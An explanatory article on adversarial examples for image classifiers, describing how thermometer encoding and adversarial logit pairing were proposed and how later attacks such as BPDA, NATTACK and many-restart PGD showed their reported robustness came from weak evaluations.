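# Thermometer encoding and adversarial logit pairing: two defenses co-authored by Ian Goodfellow and how they were broken

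## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and misleading gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a standard example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

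Researchers have proposed many defenses since, and most have failed soon after publication. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google Brain, a Google AI research group, proposed two of these in 2018. Thermometer encoding changes how a network receives pixel values, and adversarial logit pairing adds a term to the training objective. Other researchers broke both within months and found that most of the reported protection was due to weak tests.

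In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping Christian Szegedy write up the effect in 2013. The 2014 paper then introduced an attack that takes little computation and a practical way to train against it. Goodfellow also co-wrote early work on gradient masking, a failure that hides adversarial examples from an attacker without removing them. In 2019, Goodfellow helped write guidelines for testing defenses.

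### What the attacker may do

A claim that a defense works means little until its designers give a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to do.

For images, most researchers limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, written ε. The attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. In other words, ε bounds the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common budget is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an image file.

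The budget allows a program to score the test. If the change is too small to turn a cat into anything else, the original label still holds, so nobody has to be paid to label every attacked image, which would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow calls this set-up a toy game, good for basic research but a poor model of real attacks, since a real attacker can ignore the budget and put stickers on a stop sign. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept the criticism but think the set-up is still useful, because a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

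Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack may produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance. An intruder trying to fool a face-recognition lock needs a targeted attack, because the lock opens only for certain people. Targeted attacks are harder, so a defender who reports results only against them makes a weaker claim. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, still chose targeted attacks when attacking defenses on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of those classes, such as two breeds of dog, are so similar that an untargeted success may mean little.

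A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and its defense. A black-box attacker lacks some or all of this knowledge and often uses a transfer attack, which means building adversarial examples on one model and trying them on another without using the second model's gradients. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against the white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works.

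### Why small changes add up

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had earlier attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument starts from the simplest classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for a class. (A logit is such a score before the classifier turns it into a probability.) The attacker raises an input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, so every change raises the score. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n, which grows in proportion to n even though no input changes by more than ε.

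For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and the budget is 0.031, the score moves by 0.031 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.5. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities using exponentials, so raising one class's score by 9.5 multiplies the odds of that class by more than 13,000. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had size 0.1, they would typically move the score by only about 0.17.

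Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow (2017) described how this conflicts with defense. Training requires changes to a weight to have a large and predictable effect, while defense requires changes to an input to have a small or unpredictable one. Thermometer encoding was a response to this conflict.

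The arithmetic holds for linear models, but measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict its extension to deep networks. An image and its adversarial version usually lay in different linear regions of the network, and the path between them crossed more of these regions than a path in a random direction did.

### Gradient attacks, from one step to many

To attack a real network, an attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower each pixel value. The attacker can learn this from the gradient of the loss, the number that training software uses to measure the network's error. The gradient with respect to the image shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. A white-box attacker can compute it with the same routine that trains the network.

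The fast gradient sign method, from the 2014 paper, uses the gradient once. The attacker computes it at the original image x with true label y, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss and θ is the network's weights. With ε = 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

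The method is exact for a simple linear classifier. On a network whose loss curves, the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to what happens at the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and checking the direction at each one:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
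3. Project back: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how well this search works. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and networks trained on adversarial examples, so it doesn't support the conjecture for defenses that interfere with the gradient itself.

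### Adversarial training and its min-max form

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on their one-step adversarial versions. Its error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or higher, so the gain came from the direction of the changes. But in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) reported that many-step attacks, which take more computation, usually still fooled networks trained this way, and they compared the defenses of the time to a game of whack-a-mole.

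Mądry and colleagues restated the task as one problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner part by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer part by choosing weights that keep this worst loss low. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. If PGD always found the exact maximum and the final loss were close to zero, no allowed change to the training images could fool the network.

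Neither condition holds in practice. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Attacks reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy much further, by amounts that varied with the attack. Each row below uses a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.031.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Images still classified correctly |
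|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD | 45.8% |

### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

Every row of that table tests the same network. Its true robustness is the share of images that no allowed change can make it misclassify, and testing it with one-step attacks alone would have overstated this share by at least ten percentage points. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on true robustness. A successful attack shows that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also fail because the search missed one.

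An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none does, and checking every possible image is infeasible. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which gives up to 17³⁰⁷² candidate images, a number with more than 3,700 digits. Average performance is easy to estimate from a random sample, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but sampling does not work for the worst case. Mathematical proofs can give a lower limit on robustness for particular images, but mostly for networks designed with such proofs in mind, and in 2019 the robustness they guaranteed was far below what the best unproven defenses appeared to offer.

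### Masked and obfuscated gradients

A weak attack makes any model look more robust than it is. Some defenses make this problem worse by weakening the attack. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) called this gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker, but adversarial examples still exist.

Goodfellow and Papernot use a thought experiment to show that hiding the gradient doesn't correct a classifier's mistakes. If a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the picture slightly changes the percentages, so an attacker can tell which changes help. If it outputs only the word "airplane", tiny changes have no visible effect, the gradient is zero, and a gradient attack fails. But the classifier still gets wrong every picture it got wrong before. The attacker can train a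 substitute model that has usable gradients, build adversarial examples on it, and use them against the original classifier.

Masking can also arise by accident. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow and Papernot co-wrote, describes it as a defense that learning algorithms find fairly easily when trained to resist attack without further instructions. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured a clear case in an MNIST network trained on one-step adversarial examples with ε = 0.3. Applying the fast gradient sign method directly to the network produced an error rate of only 3.6%, while examples made with the same method on a different network raised it to 18.2%. A direct attack that took a small random step before one gradient step, keeping the total perturbation within the same limit, reached 34.1%. The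 loss curved sharply near each training image, so the gradient at the image itself pointed the wrong way, and a short random step was enough to escape the distortion.

In that network, training had produced the masking. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from the way a defense is built, and distinguished three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defense contains an operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable.
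- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the network or its input, so that a gradient computed from one random draw is a poor estimate of the true one.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients tend to occur when a defense runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next pass, until the gradient through the whole chain becomes too small or too large to use.

They also listed five warning signs. Each is a test result that should not occur if the attacks are working properly.

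1. One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks. In a white-box setting the many-step attack is strictly stronger, so if it does worse, its search has probably become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. The white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has, and the gradients as well. If those extra resources make the result worse, the gradients are probably misleading.
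3. Attacks without a budget fail to reach 100% success. An attacker with no limit can replace the picture altogether, and a budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image a uniform grey. A model that still appears to resist is facing a faulty attack.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Blind guessing, even with 100,000 tries per image, should not beat a search with a working guide.
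5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so success should never fall as the budget grows, and a much larger budget should bring clearly more of it.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results pass the first two checks, because twenty steps did more damage than one and direct attacks did more than transferred ones. The MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested fails the second check, with an error rate of 3.6% under direct attack and 18.2% under transferred attack. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not catch every case of masking, so a defense that passes them all may still score well only because the attack was weak.

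## Thermometer encoding: the method, the claim and the attack

An ordinary image classifier takes each pixel value as a number between 0 and 1. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) replaced that number with a row of bits that fills up as the value rises, like the column of a thermometer. The four authors, including Goodfellow, presented the method at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

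### From one number to a row of bits

With ten levels, bit k is 1 if the pixel value is greater than k/10 and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.66 is greater than the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues write the code in this order. Buckman and colleagues put the zeros first, but the order makes no difference to what a network can compute from the code.

An ordinary first layer multiplies the pixel value by a weight, so the pixel's contribution changes linearly with its value. With the thermometer code, each bit has its own weight. A pixel of 0.66 contributes w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆, and a pixel of 0.74 contributes the same sum plus w₇. Training can give w₇ any size and either sign, so the contribution can rise, fall or stay flat from one level to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to linearity in 2014, and the encoding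 removes that linearity at the input, where the attacker's changes enter the network. Rounding each pixel to one of ten values would not do this, because the network would still multiply the rounded value by a single weight.

The encoding does not guarantee robustness by itself. A change that keeps a pixel within its level has no effect. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, for example, an attacker cannot alter the code for a pixel of 0.66 but can push a pixel of 0.69 past 0.7, which flips a whole bit however small the change. Finer levels put more pixels near a boundary. With sixteen levels, each level is 0.0625 wide, almost exactly twice the budget, so an attacker can push nearly every pixel into a neighbouring level.

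The same staircase stops ordinary gradient attacks. Moving a pixel from 0.66 to 0.661 doesn't change the code, so the loss stays the same and the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero. At a boundary, the code jumps and the gradient doesn't exist. PGD therefore has no direction to follow, a clear case of shattered gradients.

### The designers' attack and their claim

Buckman and colleagues knew that PGD would not work on their networks, so they built an attack for discrete inputs, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). The "logits" in the name are scores that the attacker gives to the levels of each pixel, not the scores that the classifier gives to its classes. The attack works as follows:

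1. For each pixel, find the levels that the budget allows. Give each of them a random starting score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and rule out all other levels.
2. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blend the codes of the allowed levels in those proportions. The blend varies smoothly with the scores, so a gradient exists.
3. Run the network on the blended codes, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, and move every score a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
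4. Repeat step 3 with the new blend. At the end, give each pixel the level with the highest score.

They then used LS-PGA for adversarial training, where Mądry and colleagues had used PGD. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, the resulting network classified 79.16% of test images correctly under LS-PGA, compared with the previous best of 50.0% from Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST, the abstract of *Thermometer Encoding* reports a much smaller gain, from 93.20% to 94.30%. Even without adversarial training, a thermometer network kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If that had been right, a change to the input layer would have matched adversarial training with far less computation.

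However, the two CIFAR-10 figures come from different attacks, PGD for Mądry and colleagues' network and LS-PGA for the thermometer network. The comparison is fair only if LS-PGA searches thermometer codes about as well as PGD searches ordinary pixels.

### Warning signs in the published results

Buckman and colleagues also tried transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained thermometer network was 79.16% accurate under white-box attack but only 67.96% accurate under transfer attack. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, the figures were 94.77% and 48.67%. A white-box attacker can use transferred examples too, so the white-box figures were too high by at least 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 46 on SVHN. Athalye and colleagues cite the CIFAR-10 result as a sign that the encoding was shattering gradients.

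The networks without adversarial training showed a second sign. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 48.50% under a one-step attack and 50.50% under the many-step attack. The gap is small, but the extra steps should have lowered accuracy.

### How far LS-PGA could move

The printed settings suggest a reason, although this arithmetic does not come from either paper. For CIFAR-10, Buckman and colleagues give seven steps of size 0.01, which together change any score by at most 0.07. If a pixel has two allowed levels, raising one score and lowering the other by 0.07 closes a gap of at most 0.14. The starting scores are random, and the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The gap is smaller than 0.14 for only about 8% of pixels.

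In the other 92%, the random start alone decides the level. About half of the 8% would already start on the level that the attack favours, so the attack would switch only about 4% of pixels. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps that each moved a pixel by 2 brightness levels, which was more than enough to reach the edge of their budget of 8.

With these settings, LS-PGA was close to random noise within the budget, which would explain why more steps did not help. If the code behind the published tables used a larger step, the percentages would be higher. But a different attack did far more damage to the same networks, so the case that LS-PGA was weak doesn't depend on this calculation.

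### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Athalye and colleagues called their attack Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network unchanged and approximates only when computing the gradient. For a defense whose output looks like its input, such as a filter that removes noise, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. A thermometer code looks nothing like a pixel value, so it needs a different approximation.

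For bit k of a ten-level code, the stand-in is

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

which is zero until the pixel value x passes k/10 and then rises steadily. For x = 0.66, the ten stand-in values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0 and 0. According to the printed formula, taking the "floor" of these values (rounding them down) gives the thermometer code, but this would produce ten zeros. Rounding up gives 1111110000, so "floor" is evidently a slip. It has no effect on the method, which uses the real encoding in the forward direction.

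One step of the attack treats the pixel like this:

1. Going forward, encode 0.66 as 1111110000, run the network and compute the loss.
2. Going backward, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the ten bits.
3. Carry these gradients back to the pixel through the stand-in. Its slope is 1 for the six bits that are on and 0 for the four that are off, so the pixel's approximate gradient is the sum of the first six.
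4. Move the pixel value a small step in the direction of that sum's sign, and keep it within the budget.

If the sum is positive, the pixel might move to 0.67. Its code stays the same, but the attacker keeps the new value and continues from there. If a boundary lies within the budget, enough steps in one direction will cross it. The code then changes, and the next forward pass measures the real effect on the loss. Ordinary PGD would have stayed at 0.66 because its gradient would be zero at every step.

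The direction is only approximate. At 0.66, for instance, the sum leaves out the seventh bit, which would switch on if the pixel rose far enough. Athalye and colleagues found that such errors matter little over many steps, though BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. They ran each attack for between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on how many it needed to converge.

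They also tried using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, which was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. LS-PGA may have had a related problem. It computes gradients on blended codes that no real image produces, so a direction that raises the loss there may not raise it on a real image's code.

BPDA removed all the protection the encoding had seemed to give by itself. A thermometer network without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA at ε = 0.031. Under BPDA, it kept 1% at about half that budget and 0% at the full budget, no better than an undefended network. The accuracy of an adversarially trained thermometer network fell from 80% under LS-PGA to 30% under BPDA. Mądry and colleagues' network, which receives ordinary pixels, kept 47% in the same study.

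Athalye and colleagues had to build their own version of thermometer encoding because its designers had not released complete source code. A faulty copy could have been easier to break, but theirs reproduced both published results against LS-PGA, which is good evidence that it was faithful. Athalye and Carlini (2018) write in their conference slides that they showed their results to the designers of the defenses they studied. In the paper, Athalye and colleagues thank Aurko Roy, one of the designers of thermometer encoding, for discussion.

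### Why training against a weak attack did harm

Athalye and colleagues attribute the fact that a network with two defenses did worse than a network with one to how it was trained. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the examples used in training. This network was trained only on adversarial examples from LS-PGA, so it did not learn to resist stronger attacks.

If LS-PGA left most pixels at a random level, as the printed settings imply, the training was close to training on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had found in 2014 that training an MNIST network on noise of the same size as an attack did almost nothing to help it resist the attack. Adversarial training did help the thermometer network, which kept 30% accuracy where the version without it kept none. But Mądry and colleagues had trained against an attack that could search the whole budget, and switching to LS-PGA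 lost part of that benefit.

The 30% figure therefore applies to the defense as Buckman and colleagues proposed it. A thermometer network trained against BPDA might do better, perhaps as well as ordinary adversarial training. But the encoding added nothing by itself, so these results give no reason to expect it to add much even then.

### Later attacks

The 30% figure was an upper limit, and a later attack lowered it. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked the networks that Athalye and colleagues had trained, using only the probabilities that each network outputs. Their attack keeps a cloud of random variants around each image instead of a single candidate. In each round, it draws 300 variants, fits them into the budget, and moves the centre of the cloud towards those that come closest to fooling the network. The encoding changes in steps, but the average loss over the cloud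 changes smoothly as its centre moves, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient of the encoding.

NATTACK succeeded on 100% of images against thermometer encoding alone and on 91.2% against thermometer encoding with adversarial training. These rates count only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The adversarially trained version classified 88.5% of clean images correctly, so its accuracy fell to about 8% under attack. Against Mądry and colleagues' network, NATTACK succeeded on 47.9% of images, which leaves an accuracy of about 45%. The gap between the combined defense and plain adversarial training was thus much wider under NATTACK than under BPDA.

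Other researchers had less success with the same network. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, tried an older black-box method, where the attacker trains a substitute using only the labels that the target predicts. Li and colleagues tested two methods that query the target's probabilities. One of them, ZOO, estimates the gradient from the effect of small changes to the input. It failed completely, presumably because such changes rarely move a pixel value to a different level. The table compares these attacks on the adversarially trained thermometer network, with a budget of about 0.031.

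| Attack | What the attacker uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Output probabilities | 0.0% |
| Substitute trained on labels | Predicted labels | 1% |
| Earlier random-sampling attack | Output probabilities | 42.3% |
| BPDA | The whole network and its defense | 76.1% |
| NATTACK | Output probabilities | 91.2% |

The two sampling attacks share the same basic idea. Li and colleagues changed the weaker one step by step to find out why the other did better. Its success rate rose from 42.3% to 54.7% when they fitted the variants into the budget before measuring the loss, instead of correcting the image afterwards. Changing how they represented pixel values raised it to 83.3%, and rescaling the losses in each round raised it to 90.9%. A defender who had tested with only the first version would have reported more than half of the images as safe.

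NATTACK also beat BPDA, although BPDA uses far more information. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of result as their second warning sign, and by that criterion BPDA's approximate gradients were still misleading on this network.

Hashemi and colleagues also developed a stronger substitute attack. They added random noise to the test images, recorded the target's logits, and trained four small networks to reproduce them. Adversarial examples built on these networks fooled the thermometer network on all 100 images they tried. But the attack had no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. The average perturbation had a length (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) of 2.79, while a limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel allows a length of at most about 1.74. The result shows that an attacker can fool the network without seeing its weights, but it does not test the claim Buckman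 and colleagues made for ε = 0.031.

### Nine defenses at one conference

Athalye and colleagues counted thirteen defense papers at ICLR that year, including the one on thermometer encoding, and studied the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack. The perturbation budgets differ between papers, so these figures cannot be used to rank the defenses.

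| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into bits | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances between inputs | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
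| Randomization | Resizes and pads the image at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated likeness | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on examples made for an earlier network | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

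The figures for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend are for the defense without adversarial training.

Several of the other teams had also tested only attacks that their own defense hindered. The designers of stochastic activation pruning used a single gradient step, computed from one random draw of the network. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and reduced accuracy to zero. The designers of the randomization defense tested attacks on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Averaging over random patterns reduced accuracy to zero here as well. PixelDefend's designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA avoided the problem by replacing the difficult part with an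 approximation in the backward pass.

The two defenses without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for them. They noted, however, that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult to apply at the scale of ImageNet, and that training only on changes with a fixed limit per pixel gave little protection against changes measured in other ways.

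## Adversarial logit pairing: the method, the claim and the attack

Adversarial training survived Athalye and colleagues' attacks, but nobody had yet made it work well on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried to do so in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They trained on 53 graphics processors for about six days and added a term to the training objective that they called adversarial logit pairing (ALP).

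### The pairing term

Ordinary adversarial training shows the network an altered picture of a cat with the label "cat". Nothing in the loss links the altered picture to the particular clean picture it came from. ALP adds this link by penalizing differences between the logits of the two pictures. For m training images, the network minimizes

J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ))

Here J is the adversarial training loss, f(xᵢ) and f(x̃ᵢ) are the logits of clean image i and its adversarial version, and λ is the weight of the pairing term. Kannan and colleagues used squared differences for the distance D.

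Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and ship, gives a clean photograph of a cat the logits (6, 2, 1) and the adversarial version (4, 3, 1). It labels both pictures correctly, with probabilities of about 98% and 71%, so the classification losses are small, about 0.02 and 0.35. The squared differences between the logits add up to 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. With λ = 0.5, the pairing term adds 2.5, far more than the classification losses, so training will mostly push the two sets of logits closer together.

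The term can also change even when the probabilities stay the same. Adding 1 to all three adversarial logits raises the sum from 5 to 6 but does not affect the probabilities. Kannan and colleagues tried a related penalty on the probabilities and found that pairing the logits consistently did better on MNIST.

### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

To measure how much the pairing itself contributed, Kannan and colleagues also paired random clean images, which usually belong to different classes. To their surprise, this clean logit pairing seemed to work almost as well as adversarial training. On SVHN it kept 39.1% accuracy under PGD, against 44.4% for adversarial training. They suspected it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalizing logit size directly. This variant, logit squeezing, kept 86.4% on MNIST, against 93.2% for adversarial training.

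Both variants add random noise to the training images but need no adversarial examples. This saves a lot of compute, since adversarial training with k attack steps takes roughly k times as long as ordinary training.

However, small logits do not by themselves make a network robust. Dividing every logit by ten leaves the highest one highest, so every image keeps its predicted label and every adversarial example still works. Any real gain in robustness would have to come from something else the penalty changes during training.

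### The ImageNet claim

Kannan and colleagues reported that an InceptionV3 network trained with ALP had 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted white-box attack with a budget of 16/255. For the same network, their adversarial training without pairing, on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, gave 3.9%, and the best earlier defense gave 1.5%. ResNet-101 reached 30.2% with ALP.

Kannan and colleagues reported the lowest accuracy over eight kinds of attack, but none of the attacks took more than 10 steps or changed a pixel by more than 2 brightness levels per step. An attack that starts at the clean image therefore needs eight steps to reach the 16-level limit on changes to each pixel, which leaves at most two for corrections.

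Comparing direct and transferred attacks, which had counted against thermometer encoding, revealed no problem with ALP. The ALP network had 27.9% accuracy under direct attacks and 46.7% under transferred ones, and direct attacks are expected to do more damage. The ImageNet results give only the worst case over all the attacks, so a reader could not check whether ten-step attacks did more damage than one-step attacks.

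The paper also reports that adversarial examples built on an ALP network cut the accuracy of Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%, a result that does not depend on how robust ALP is. Ensemble adversarial training was then the best defense against transfer attacks on ImageNet.

### Why targeted attacks favour the defender

Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, in both training and testing, and cited Athalye and colleagues' advice as the reason. That advice suits a researcher trying to break a defense, because a dog labelled as a container ship is clearly not a mix-up between similar breeds.

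The same choice makes the test easier for a defender to pass. An attacker who cannot get a beagle classified as a container ship may still get it classified as a fox, which is also an error. An untargeted attacker can aim for whichever of the 999 wrong labels is closest. In Kannan and colleagues' tests, the attacker had to aim for a random label or the least likely one. They counted any wrong label as an error, even when the attack missed its target, but the attacker was still not searching for the closest wrong label.

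### Longer attacks on a released network

In July 2018, four months after the ALP paper appeared, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye published *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They took the code and a trained network that Kannan and colleagues had released, and first raised only the number of PGD steps, from the default of 20 to 100. This change alone significantly lowered the network's accuracy.

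They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps with the same budget of 16/255. Under targeted attack, the network gave the correct label for 0.6% of images and the attacker's chosen label for 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An undefended network did about as badly at this budget.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected to three of the designers' choices. In Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem, the defender lowers the loss on adversarial images only. Engstrom and colleagues write the ALP objective as

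L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(f(θ, x), f(θ, x + δ))

where the true label y appears only with the clean image x. The adversarial image x + δ enters only through the pairing term, so nothing directly penalizes a wrong label on it. This fits the network they attacked, but the loss J in the ALP paper also includes labelled adversarial images.

They also objected to training on targeted examples. The attacker in the min-max problem looks for the change that most raises the loss on the true label. A targeted attacker instead lowers the loss on one particular wrong label and may miss an easier mistake, so the network trains against something weaker than the worst case. Finally, they pointed out that Athalye and colleagues' advice was for evaluating attacks. It does not justify training on targeted examples or calling a defense secure because it resists them.

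Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images to see why short attacks had failed. They drew the loss as the height of a surface, with one axis following the sign of the gradient and the other a random direction. Around some images, the ALP network's surface was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's, and a search that follows the slope can get stuck on such bumps. They also traced the loss step by step during attacks and found that attacks on the ALP network generally took longer but still succeeded.

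### The designers' reply

Engstrom and colleagues write that the designers acknowledged the result in private correspondence. But the designers said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models that they were still investigating. The code page for *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* confirms that the models differed. The broken network was a ResNet-v2-50 for 64 × 64 pixel images, while the published figures were for InceptionV3 and ResNet-101.

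The attack therefore didn't directly disprove the 27.9% figure. But it showed that a network trained with ALP could look robust to a 20-step attack yet have almost no robustness, and Kannan and colleagues had tested their own networks with even fewer steps.

### Restarts and larger steps

That October, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested logit pairing more widely in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They objected that Engstrom and colleagues had tested only one network, trained on clean images, although Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues had also left out the two variants that need less computation. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and also tested a released ALP network that Kannan and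 colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet.

They searched for the most damaging step size and number of steps, then ran PGD from many random starting points. An image counted as correctly classified only if every run failed. On MNIST, their logit-squeezing network had 70.6% accuracy under the usual attack of 40 small steps. Its accuracy fell to 39.0% with 200 much larger steps and to 5.0% with 10,000 restarts. Their copy may have been somewhat weaker than the original, since Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4% accuracy under the usual attack. The released Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% with more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

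Restarts matter because the distorted loss surface makes success depend on where the search begins. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on single images, and for some images only a few starting points led to an adversarial example. If one run in a thousand succeeds on an image, 10,000 runs have a more than 99.99% chance of finding an adversarial example.

Such an attack takes a great deal of computation, as many as two million gradient steps per image on MNIST. On their code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, Mosbach and colleagues invited others to find attacks that need less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced one that changes random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help the attack, and needs only the network's output scores. The table shows the accuracy left by one run of at most 20,000 queries, next to Mosbach and colleagues'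 results with PGD. The perturbation budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | PGD, usual settings | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

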